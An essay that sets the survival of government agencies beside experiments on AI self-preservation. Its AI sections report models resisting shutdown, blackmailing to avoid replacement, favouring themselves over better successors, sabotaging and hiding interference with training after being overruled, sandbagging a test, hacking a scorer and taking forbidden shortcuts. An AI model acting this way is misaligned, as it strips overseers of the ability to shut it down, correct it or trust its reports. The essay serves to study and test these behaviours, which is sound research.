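After the ninth year the hazard drops back to roughly its early level, which could reflect entrenchment, selection or both. If agencies kept becoming more entrenched, the hazard should keep falling, but beyond eighteen years it is only slightly lower than between nine and eighteen. Obsolescence might be offsetting some of the protection that comes with age.

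### The closures and court fights of 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's second administration began cutting federal bodies in January 2025, when Republicans also controlled both chambers of Congress. The United States Agency for International Development (USAID) was in the position that Lewis had found most dangerous, since it was created in 1961, when Democrats held the presidency and Congress. A 1998 law recognizing USAID as an agency gave it a legal defense, but the administration froze its spending and removed most of its staff without waiting for Congress to repeal the law. Staff unions and aid groups sued, but the State Department took over what was left on July 1, 2025.

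The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did better when its parent department planned to halve its workforce. A judge ruled the plan unlawful in September 2026, as reported in ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026). According to *Judge rules Trump administration plan to cut FEMA workforce in half* (Williams, 2026), the plan violated protections that Congress had set for the agency. Because the threat came from officials above FEMA, a determined director could have done little without both the law and someone willing to sue.

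A court can also merely delay changes to an agency. Heckman (2026), in *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*, reports an October order that stopped the Department of Agriculture from moving about 2,600 employees or closing the affected offices, but only while the case continues. In June 2026 a judge barred the administration from dismantling the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a federally funded laboratory, but Waldman (2026), in *A judge said the Trump administration can't dismantle a weather research center*, warns that the damage may already be done. Staff who have left for other jobs may not return after such a ruling.

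Legal protection also depends on how much judges trust the government. Courts normally presume that officials have acted properly. *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026) documents conduct since January 2025 that has led courts to stop presuming this of the administration. The same statute might protect an agency less against a government that judges trusted more.

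These disputes reveal a weakness in the counts, because an agency that loses half its staff but keeps its name and legal form still counts as alive under every definition in the first table. There are too few disputes to show how often a statute saves an agency.

### Defenses that founders built and selection kept

Outside supporters can keep an agency alive where a statute alone might not. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to eliminate in the 1980s and 1990s. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment closed, while the National Endowment for the Arts survived. The article attributes the endowment's survival partly to its lively network of supporters. A shrewd director could have built such a network, or it could have grown because artists and museums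 needed the money.

For legal design, the records support a combination of foresight and selection. Founders establish some agencies by statute, and selection then raises the share of agencies that have one, as in the earlier example of a hundred agencies. If the yearly hazard were 3% for agencies with a statute and 6% for the rest, the ratio Lewis estimated, that share would rise from half to about 65% in twenty years. Each founder was trying to protect only one agency, but the whole government has become harder to reorganize, the outcome that concerned Lewis (2004) in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*.

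Boards complicate this account because, if the New Deal estimates are right, selection works against board-run agencies for their first six years and in their favor after that. A founder who chooses a board to help an agency last in the long run also takes the risk that it won't survive its early years.

Statutory agencies may also last longer because Congress passes laws mainly for agencies that already have broad support, and that support keeps them open. The statistics can't easily separate the effect of the statute from the effect of the support. The FEMA ruling is better evidence that statutes matter, because the judge relied on the statutory protections. But USAID had a statute too, and the administration emptied the agency before anyone could enforce the law.

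## What experiments on AI models show

Researchers can run an AI model through the same situation thousands of times and change a single sentence. This comes much closer to a controlled comparison than studies of organizations can, because nobody can close the same agency both with and without a statute supporting it. It is harder to make the model treat the situation as real.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

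In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) of Palisade Research report more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of simple math problems, asking for them one at a time. Partway through, the model was warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. A model complied by asking anyway, which ended the run. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer later problems.

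The models differed a great deal. According to Thorstad, the three most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction added that it should allow shutdown even if this interrupted the task, and 2% when the instruction was also said to take priority over literally every other one.

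Developers usually put standing rules in the system prompt, a text the model receives before the user's first message. Surprisingly, models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials, despite an explicit instruction not to.

In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda ran a similar test for Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before acting. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs.

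| What Gemini 2.5 Pro was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| To shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations. (With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.)

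The 7% looks worse than it is, because any action other than asking for the next problem counted as a failure, even saving work or handing in answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. Gemini sometimes failed by taking no action at all, apparently believing that this was how to accept shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told it to keep asking for problems.

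Whenever Gemini failed to comply after a warning, its reasoning mentioned finishing the task or not losing its progress, and it still had answers to hand in. This fits reasoned self-preservation as a means of finishing the task. So does its full compliance once the task was over, when it had nothing left to gain by continuing to run. A trained habit of getting past whatever blocks a task would also fit, as long as the habit stops when the task ends. Survival as a final goal fits poorly, since the threat of a wipe made no difference.

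### Narrow and general self-preservation

In the discussion below the post, Nanda distinguished two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the model from finishing a task, and resists for only as long as that is true. In the general kind, reinforcement learning has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice, even if instructions can override that tendency. Nanda thinks that narrow self-preservation and attempts to follow instructions explain all the results, and that the results are therefore no evidence of the general kind.

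One reader replied that the narrow kind is already the one to worry about, because a model without lasting goals could still find a reason to resist in each new task. On this view, the clear instruction shows only that explicit orders influence present models more than this line of reasoning does. In the earlier inequality, the instruction raised *c* without changing the gain from resisting. Developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and the reader expects training on longer tasks to make such reasoning more powerful.

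Nanda answers, as critics of this argument usually do, that such a model can take its limits from its instructions too. Developers could, for example, tell it never to do anything its creators would disapprove of if they knew everything about it. But Nanda thought a general order to respect the user's intentions would not have stopped the resistance in this test, because the model was in a strange situation and couldn't tell what the user intended.

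That concession matters because a coding agent's users will rarely have thought about shutdown before it happens. The two sides agree about why Gemini resisted but disagree about whether written limits will keep working as models take on longer and less familiar tasks, a question that a short math quiz can't settle.

Palisade's researchers agree that a drive to finish tasks explains much of the resistance, and say they never attributed it to a general wish to survive. They found that DeepMind's wording about priority did not end resistance in every model they tested. In DeepMind's setup, Palisade's clearer prompts worked less well than DeepMind's. Researchers who try enough prompts can probably find one that removes almost any unwanted behavior, so finding one doesn't mean the behavior is unimportant.

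Thorstad finds the results mostly reassuring because the models weren't about to do any serious harm, the evidence came from one task, and most of the resistance that continued despite an instruction came from Grok 4. The last point may understate the problem, because models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt. Thorstad also suggests that models comply when they know the reason for a shutdown, and cites the runs in which Gemini learned of its replacement. But Gemini already complied every time before it learned the reason, so those runs can't show that the reason helped.

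### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment" put 16 models in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model reads emails from which it can infer that a supervisor plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic, as quoted by Willison, reports that models from every developer sometimes resorted to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

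A reader of DeepMind's post cited this study as apparent evidence that models resist even when nobody has given them a specific goal. If so, narrow self-preservation can't be the whole explanation. General self-preservation could explain the rest, but so could imitation, because guilty secrets and deadlines are common in thrillers.

Further training experiments at Anthropic add to the earlier evidence for imitation. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on examples in which an AI declined to misbehave in situations much like the tests, and the average rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the same examples so that the AI also discussed its values, the rate fell to 3%. They got an equally good result from a much smaller set of examples in which a human user had the ethical problem and the AI gave advice. The model seems to have drawn on a general idea of what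 kind of character it was. If the misbehavior had been a narrow habit tied to certain situations, examples of correct behavior in similar situations should have worked better. But like the stories about admirable AI, this training might also suppress misbehavior that came from reasoning about survival.

Migliarini and colleagues tried to measure self-preservation without a dramatic scenario. They also avoided asking models whether they want to survive, because training teaches many of them to say no. Instead, they gave 23 models 1,000 decisions about whether to replace an installed system with one whose test scores were up to five percentage points better on average. Each model made every decision twice, once as the installed system and once as the proposed replacement. Each decision has four possible results.

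| Advice as the installed system | Advice as the replacement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old system | Upgrade | Favors itself in both roles |
| Upgrade | Upgrade | Consistent |
| Keep the old system | Keep the old system | Consistent |
| Upgrade | Keep the old system | Favors the other system in both roles |

The self-preservation rate is the share of decisions in the top row. It ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models scored above 40%. A model choosing at random would score 25%, but another 25% of its decisions would fall in the bottom row. Decisions in the bottom row were extremely rare, so chance explains little of the pattern.

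Models with high scores often invented costs of switching when they were the installed system, then dismissed the same costs when they were the replacement. This inconsistency was most common when the two systems were less than two points apart, and in some models it persisted under direct orders. One version of Qwen3-30B still favored itself in 32% of decisions after it was told to accept replacement.

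Qwen3-8B scored 85.6% when it answered immediately and 41.6% when it reasoned first. If the models' answers came from reasoning that survival would serve some goal, more time to reason should have raised their scores, or at least not lowered them. The drop fits imitation better. A model cast as the candidate may argue like a job applicant, and one cast as the installed system like an employee who might lose theirs. Longer reasoning could let the model detect that the numbers are the same, but it could also let it detect what the researchers are looking for.

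A model can get a low score without having good judgment. In a version with real product names and published test results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every rival, including some with worse results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, though both had better results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Loyalty to a product family could come from what a model has read about such families or from deliberate training, and the experiment doesn't show which.

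### Blocked routes and high stakes

The thriller plots and job disputes might be prompting models to play a part. To reduce this risk, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven routine computer tasks. One was to finish some analyses before the machine running them went out of service, and another was to keep a cloud service going on a small budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. Each model attempted eight versions of each task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%).

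The versions differed from one another in one respect at a time:

| Change to the task | Effect on the shortcut rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rules made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Existential language added to the critical version | −0.5 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless for the task | −7.6 |

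These figures imply that about 18 of the 86 cases came from versions that permitted the shortcut, so the rate of actual rule-breaking was closer to 4%.

None of the models responded to the existential language to any clear extent, though a model playing the threatened machine of science fiction should have. Their behavior depended on whether the shortcut would get the job done. In 74 of 83 cases that an audit confirmed as task-related shortcuts, the model had tried the official procedure first. This pattern could come from reasoning from the task to the shortcut, or from a habit of getting past obstacles that training had strengthened. Neither explanation requires a wish to survive, and most of the seven tasks didn't threaten the model's own operation.

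Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. When a blocked procedure left a budget short, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and stopped. GPT-5.5 was presumably as capable as the other models of identifying a shortcut that would work, so the difference probably lies in how much weight it gives the rules. In follow-up runs on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts when the official route was blocked. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4 of 18, as did adding an approved way to report the problem.

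Results with older models also suggest that goals matter more than pressure. In *SchemeArena* (2026), stating an explicit long-term goal in the prompt raised the scheming rate to 74–81% in four models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding pressure made little further difference. This supports the idea that having a goal leads a model to protect it, but the researchers supplied the goal. A model that schemes for a goal in its prompt may not have that goal after the session ends.

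### Models that protect other models

Some models behave very differently when the scenario includes another AI. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Yang gave decisions about shutdown to four models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3. Mentioning a peer AI raised GPT-4o's rate of self-preservation from 1% to 43% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 2% to 83%. Yang found three patterns across the four models: getting around the decision, refusing it on principle, and complying fully.

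Narrow self-preservation doesn't obviously predict this jump, because a colleague who could take over the work should, if anything, make a model's own survival less useful for its task. Imitation explains the jump better, since human writing is full of comrades who stand together. But a peer also changes the situation in other ways. For example, a model might infer that the two systems have a joint project.

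Yang also found that models protected peers when not facing shutdown themselves. AOinform's *Искусственный интеллект выступил против отключения других ИИ-агентов* (2026) reports second-hand that agents in a study from Stuttgart and Oxford tried to prevent a partner's shutdown in 38.3% of cases. A drive for its own survival can't explain why a model would do this unless it expects the partner to protect it in return.

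Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that newer models sometimes interfered on another model's behalf. In one fictional scenario, an AI laboratory is about to train a model in a way that may remove its ability to report on its own states. The agent assisting with the research has already objected, and the team has overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the training in 19 of 20 runs and concealed its interference in 11. Nine of the eleven other models interfered openly in at least a quarter of their runs. Only one of the eleven, Kimi K2.6, concealed its interference, and it did so in a single run.

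Nothing in this scenario threatens the agent itself. The agent seems to act more like an employee sabotaging a project on moral grounds than an official defending her job. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for scenarios that produce such failures, and developed this one partly with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the rates are not a fair ranking of models or an estimate of how often this would happen in ordinary use.

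### Changes over the course of training

If reinforcement learning strengthens self-preservation, the change should be visible across copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on the same 76 prompts. A second model judged whether each answer contained worrying reasoning, for example about evading shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior.

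The rate was 25% after training on example answers and 38% after training on comparisons between answers. During the next stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, it reached 46% at step 200, then declined to 12% in the final model. The rate also fell overall in a larger version of the model, from 36% to 22%.

Most of the early rise came before reinforcement learning started. The peak at step 200 may be noise, because the copies saved shortly before and after it scored between 34% and 38%. The later fall is better supported, and it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on math and code steadily makes models more self-preserving. The lack of a steady increase roughly fits the earlier calculation if the problems never include an interruption that the model could avoid, though the rate should then have stayed level rather than fallen.

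The method may explain part of the fall. The researchers cut off every answer at the same length, and models often learn to reason for longer during this kind of training, so the judge may have seen less of the later models' conclusions. Two judges agreed on only 69% of the answers on average. The researchers also prompted the models for text rather than for long tasks with tools, where a model would be more likely to meet obstacles.

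### Models that suspect a test

Any of these results could be misleading if the models realized that they were in an experiment. A model that suspects a shutdown is part of the test may resist it for that reason. One reader of DeepMind's post asked why the original instruction to allow shutdown had not been enough, since someone taking a quiz who was told to let others take her pen wouldn't hide it. The reply compared the test to an escape room, where an announcement that picking up the key will end the game sounds like part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind found that Gemini failed to comply in 16% of the runs in which it had received a warning. In 89% of those failures, Gemini's reasoning included the idea that the shutdown might be part of the challenge, so it failed to comply without writing this in only about 2% of the runs with a warning.

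Telling a model that it is being tested can also improve its behavior. When Migliarini and colleagues added the words "This is an evaluation", the version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering favored itself in 20% of decisions instead of 33%. The version that answers immediately did not improve. This weakens the case that reasoning corrects the bias, because some of the improvement seen with reasoning may come from recognizing the test.

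The same doubt applies to Anthropic's progress with blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original tests. But in a passage of its Haiku 4.5 report quoted by Willison, Anthropic declined to give full results for those tests. The model often wrote that it recognized them, so Anthropic did not trust them to show what it would do in a real situation of that kind. The improvements in tests unlike the training examples are better evidence of a real change, but a model may recognize those tests too.

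Models seem to show less suspicion when tasks look ordinary. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of suspicion in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and in ten of those the model did not take the shortcut. Lynch and colleagues found such signs in 12 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20 runs in the laboratory scenario. The model concealed its interference in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspicion affected concealment. Both studies counted only suspicion that a model put into words.

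### Two incidents at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that they seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Their behavior fits fitness-seeking much better than a drive to survive, especially since some agents ended their own runs to gather information for the others.

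In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a case closer to the coding agent's Friday deadline. According to IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), an internal model working as a research assistant read in a chat that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an outside job that would restart it, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it moved itself to the new system.

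The model met most of the conditions for reasoned self-preservation, since it foresaw the shutdown and thought of a way around it. It did not restart itself in secret, perhaps because some other consideration outweighed the gain or because the open route seemed more likely to work. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not consider the behavior misaligned, but warned that other failures could be more serious in a model that prepares for shutdown. It is unclear from the account whether the model was trying to keep itself running or only to keep the research going. The handover notes would have helped the research even if a different model had picked them up.

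## Tests that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could learn more about the motives of OpenAI's research assistant by telling the same model about its shutdown in two separate tests, one where a better model is ready to take over and one where there is no replacement. If it considers restarting itself only when there is no replacement, it was probably protecting the research.

A useful test changes something that matters to only one explanation. The table gives each explanation's predictions for five such changes, assuming no other explanation applies.

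| What changes | Reasoned self-preservation | Selection | Entrenchment | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The threat is of a new kind | A new defense that fits the threat | The old defenses, even if they don't fit | Protection if the threat also hurts dependents | Whatever characters do in the most similar examples |
| Survival no longer serves the goal | Resistance stops | Resistance continues | Protection continues | Resistance continues if the situation still resembles the examples |
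| A better successor would serve the goal | Acceptance, or help with the handover | Resistance continues | Protection continues unless the successor also serves the dependents | Depends on how the examples treat successors |
| The history of selection is different | Little change | The defense is rarer or more common | Little change | Little change unless the examples differ too |
| The dependents leave | A search for other defenses | Little change at first | Protection falls | Little change |

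**A new kind of threat.** If Congress has always closed agencies by repealing their laws, the surviving agencies will tend to have laws that are hard to repeal. Such laws help much less against an administration that removes the staff, as happened at USAID. A director who reasons about the danger might look for someone with the right to sue. Suppose the coding agent's engineers never switch it off but plan to erase its working notes every night, so that it can't finish a long job. An agent with only a habit of ignoring shutdown notices would not react to this plan, but one that reasons from the unfinished list would treat it as the same problem as a shutdown. An agent with a general habit of getting past obstacles might also react, so the test can rule out only narrow habits.

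**A goal that survival no longer serves.** This test requires researchers to know what the goal is, which is hard with people. A director protecting her pension will keep fighting for her agency after its work is done. A government could guarantee the pension first and see whether she stops. With an AI model, researchers can write the goal into the prompt, as Google DeepMind did with the math problems. If the model still resists shutdown after achieving the goal, it may have a trained habit, or survival may have become a final goal.

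**A better successor.** Leaders who care about the work should hand it to a body that would do it better, as Britain's museums council did. Besides swapping AI models' roles, Migliarini and colleagues asked them to compare the two systems as an outsider, because a sensible adviser might keep an old system when the gain is small. Models in that role often did. Overall, though, models playing the replacement tended to agree with the outsider, while the most biased models agreed with it weakly or not at all when playing the installed system.

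In another version of the test, the installed system was known to produce more malicious or vulnerable code than its equally capable replacement. One version of Qwen3-30B favored itself in 78% of these decisions, about the same as in the main test, while gpt-oss-20b's rate fell from 55% to 37%. A model reasoning from its company's interests should have chosen the safer replacement in both roles. Qwen's behavior looks more like staying in character.

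**A different history of selection.** Governments differ in how often they close agencies. If old agencies are equally well defended where closures are common and where they are rare, selection probably isn't the reason for their defenses. If they are better defended where closures are common, the reason could be either selection or officials' greater fear of closure. New agencies would help to separate the two, since fear can affect an agency in its first year but selection needs time to remove the undefended ones.

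**The loss of dependents.** A government could find hospitals another source of helium before trying to close its helium reserve. If opposition to the closure then disappears, the hospitals' dependence was protecting the reserve. A director who had been counting on the hospitals would look for new allies. OpenAI did something similar when it gave newer models more of GPT-4o's warmth before withdrawing GPT-4o again, but it changed several other things over the same six months.

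### Separating survival from change with the Price equation

Suppose the share of agencies with a legal defense rises. Some undefended agencies may have closed or acquired a defense. The population geneticist George Price devised an equation that separates these two parts of the change.

Let *z* be 1 for an agency that has a legal defense and 0 for one that doesn't. Let *w* be 1 for an agency that survives the period and 0 for one that closes, and let Δ*z* be the change in a surviving agency's own *z*. Then

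change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*,

where *w̄* is the share of agencies that survive and E means the average over all the agencies at the start. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when defended agencies survive more often than undefended ones.

In a hypothetical group of 100 agencies, 50 are defended. Over ten years, 45 of the defended agencies (90%) and 30 of the others (60%) survive. Then 15 of the undefended survivors adopt the defense, and the government founds no new agencies.

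- Survival: Cov(*w*, *z*) is 0.45 − 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.075. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.1, so unequal survival takes the defended share from 0.5 to 0.6.
- Change within survivors: E(*w*Δ*z*) is 15/100, or 0.15. Dividing by 0.75 gives 0.2, which takes the share from 0.6 to 0.8.

The 0.2 may include changes that involved no reasoning, so it should not be labeled "reasoning". Some of the fifteen agencies may have copied a neighbor, and others may have obeyed a new law that gave every agency a board. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, apply the equation to firms and other institutions and call this part an exploration or innovation effect, but that name may not fit these agencies either. To find out which agencies reasoned, a researcher would have to learn who proposed each change, when, and why.

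The 0.1 also needs careful interpretation, because large agencies might be more likely both to have a legal defense and to survive, even if the defense does nothing. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of reindeer, which may die because a wolverine catches the slow ones or because an avalanche buries whichever happen to be there. We can't tell from survival rates alone which of these happened. Selection is also compatible with choice, since firms often go bankrupt because of their managers' deliberate decisions.

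Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, raise a less familiar problem. To learn how much difference selection made, we have to ask what would have happened without it. Suppose 75% of both groups had survived, leaving 37.5 agencies of each kind on average. If half of the undefended ones then adopted the defense, as before, the defended share would be 56.25/75, or 0.75. The actual share was 0.8, so unequal survival made a difference of only 0.05, half of what the equation assigns to it. The reason is that some of the agencies that closed would have adopted the defense if they had lasted. (This assumes that they would have done so at the same rate as the survivors.)

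Without adoption the share would have been 0.6, so adoption made a difference of 0.2. The two differences add up to 0.25, but the share rose by 0.3. When selection and change within survivors interact, as they do here, no way of dividing the total between them is correct for every purpose.

Selection can also occur without changing the average. If a government closed its weakest agencies along with the powerful ones that annoyed it most, the average strength of agencies' defenses might not change. Andersen and Holm use the equation to study selection that narrows or widens the differences between firms.

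The same arithmetic works for AI systems in use. If more of a company's agents resist removal than a year ago, the company may have kept the resistant ones or updated the others in a way that made them resist. This arithmetic is harder to apply to the training of a single model, because nobody can yet list the computations inside the model and count the ones that survived.

### Records and comparisons for organizations

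Papers written before anyone knew the outcome are better evidence of foresight than later interviews. For the March of Dimes, board minutes and rejected proposals from before the vaccine trial could show whether O'Connor was already asking how the foundation would continue without polio. The rejected proposals would be especially useful because they could show whether the board turned down the best use of its money for public health to keep the foundation open.

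The researcher also needs records from organizations that closed. Suppose 80% of surviving charities had a written plan for life after their first mission, but 80% of closed charities did too. The survivors' figure would then be little evidence that planning helped them survive. Survivors are more likely to have a maintained archive, so a researcher who picks the easiest cases to study will tend to leave out the failures.

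Sunset clauses allow another test because they set a date when an agency will expire unless it is renewed. A researcher could match agencies with a clause to agencies without one by age, budget, legal origin and type of work, then count how often each agency asked to meet with legislators. If agencies with a clause asked for four meetings in an ordinary year and twelve in the year before expiry, while the matched agencies asked for four throughout, this would be good evidence that officials respond to the date. Selection alone wouldn't produce such a rise within one agency. The count should exclude meetings that legislators requested, since they have their own reasons to review an agency that is about to expire.

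Even among matched agencies, legislators may put sunset clauses on the ones they already distrust, which could explain some of the nearly threefold hazard in the 2016 study of federal agencies. A better test would use an arbitrary rule, such as a sunset clause for every agency founded after a certain date, because agencies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise be much alike.

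Unfamiliar threats are useful tests because no one can have a stock response to them. In 2025, the first federal agencies to lose their staff without a change in the law had few recent examples to follow, while agencies threatened later could copy whatever had worked. Researchers could compare the early responses with the late ones. A good early response would suggest reasoning, especially if internal messages showed officials working it out, but a good late response might only have been copied from other agencies.

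### Training the same model in different ways

AI researchers can also repeat a model's training under different conditions. They could train three copies of one pretrained model on the same coding tasks. One copy would never be interrupted, one would lose reward by stopping when told, and one would receive full reward for stopping when told. If selection produces shutdown resistance, the resistance should grow mainly in the copy that loses reward. If the resistance comes from imitation, all three copies should start with it, and the training should make little difference unless it rewards or penalizes resistance.

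Including a copy that gets full reward for stopping helps because a model that has seen many interruptions may understand them better just from practice, regardless of how much reward it lost. Researchers would also have to train each version several times, since chance can affect what a model learns, and test each one on threats that never came up in training.

Researchers could save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages of training. Resistance to interruption that is present before reinforcement learning starts probably comes from pretraining or example answers. If resistance rises soon after training introduces interruptions that reduce reward, selection is the more likely cause. If it appears only when the model becomes able to plan on other tasks, reasoning may be responsible. Ordinary training changes all of these factors at about the same time, so checkpoints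 are most useful when the copies differ in only one respect.

Researchers can test the imitation explanation by changing the pretraining text, as Tice and colleagues did. Their filter flagged about 9% of the text, including most discussion of AI and stories about sinister machines. A more precise test would remove only stories in which someone pleads or schemes to stay alive, and leave other writing about AI in place. The remaining text would still contain the fear of death, which appears nearly everywhere in human writing. Each of their pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. But adding documents about well-behaved AI during only the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the benefit, so some versions of the test could need much less computing.

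The two experiments would be most informative together. Suppose that removing survival stories lowers a model's chance of carrying on through an interruption from 10% to 1%. Applying the earlier calculation, in which 5% of episodes contain a costly interruption, to 300 updates gives:

| Pretraining text | Before the updates | After 300 updates with costly interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10% | about 50% |
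| Survival stories removed | 1% | about 1.2% |

In this example the habit becomes common only if the model has the stories and also faces interruptions that put it at a disadvantage. Both are real causes, but a researcher who changed only the stories would credit imitation, and one who changed only the interruptions would credit selection.

### Changing what a model believes

A reward-seeker can be hard to recognize because it behaves as intended whenever the intended behavior earns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work.

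In one test, researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos, news articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then get the same coding tasks. If each tends to write what its grader supposedly likes, the model is following the grader rather than the users.

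The documents have to describe the two as conflicting. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues changed only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others would want the same thing. The documents also never describe an AI acting on the grader's preference, because the model might then imitate that AI.

To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader, possibly because that model had learned its role least well.

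They then tested four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew between the early and late checkpoints. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints were just better at absorbing documents.

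In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what it believed would be rewarded. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that takes its reward into account, which a model with only fixed habits would not do. But the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the method can't distinguish a fitness-seeker from a schemer.

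Changing another of the model's beliefs might distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from a schemer. Researchers could give one copy documents saying that the grader's scores still determine how developers change the model, and give another copy documents saying that the scores no longer affect anything. The model that wants a high score should keep trying to please the grader in both cases, while a schemer would have no reason to if it believed the scores had no consequences.

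Researchers could also use this method to study shutdown resistance. They could train one copy of a model on documents in which the next model finishes its predecessor's work, and another copy on documents in which the next model abandons it. In the earlier inequality, this changes *p*, the chance that the list gets done if the agent complies. An agent that reasons from its task should resist shutdown more when it believes the work will be abandoned. Putting the same information in the prompt is simpler, but a model may take it as a hint about what the researchers want.

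### Finding a motive after the fact

Developers will sometimes have to explain a model's unexpected action without time to train new models. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on such investigations, starts from the problem that a harmful action may come from confusion. The UK's AI Security Institute is working on the same problem, and its *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that even alarming behavior, such as deleting material that could lead to a model's shutdown, often has innocent explanations.

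In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya draw on more than 20 test situations they built. They recommend testing surprising behavior that has several plausible causes, in a realistic setting with unambiguous instructions and nothing that nudges the model toward the behavior. One of their early designs failed because it included a nudge, a note from an earlier instance warning the model that its operators would retrain it if it mentioned certain files. If the model then left those files out of its report, it might have been protecting itself or just following the note.

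Their best example is of sandbagging, or deliberately scoring low. DeepSeek's R1 read that a model scoring above 50% on an arithmetic test would not be deployed and would lose some of its abilities through further training. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, R1 kept quoting a sentence about the developers wanting to see whether it could be deployed, and concluded that they were asking for a low score. What looks like self-preservation may therefore have been an attempt to do what the developers wanted.

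When Gerson and Aditya removed that sentence, made the document longer, and marked the part about consequences as for developers only, the rate fell to 6.5%. In another version, they moved the consequences to a list of past changes at the end, with a note that the policy still applied, and the rate fell to 4.2%. The rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 32% to zero, though this is harder to interpret because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

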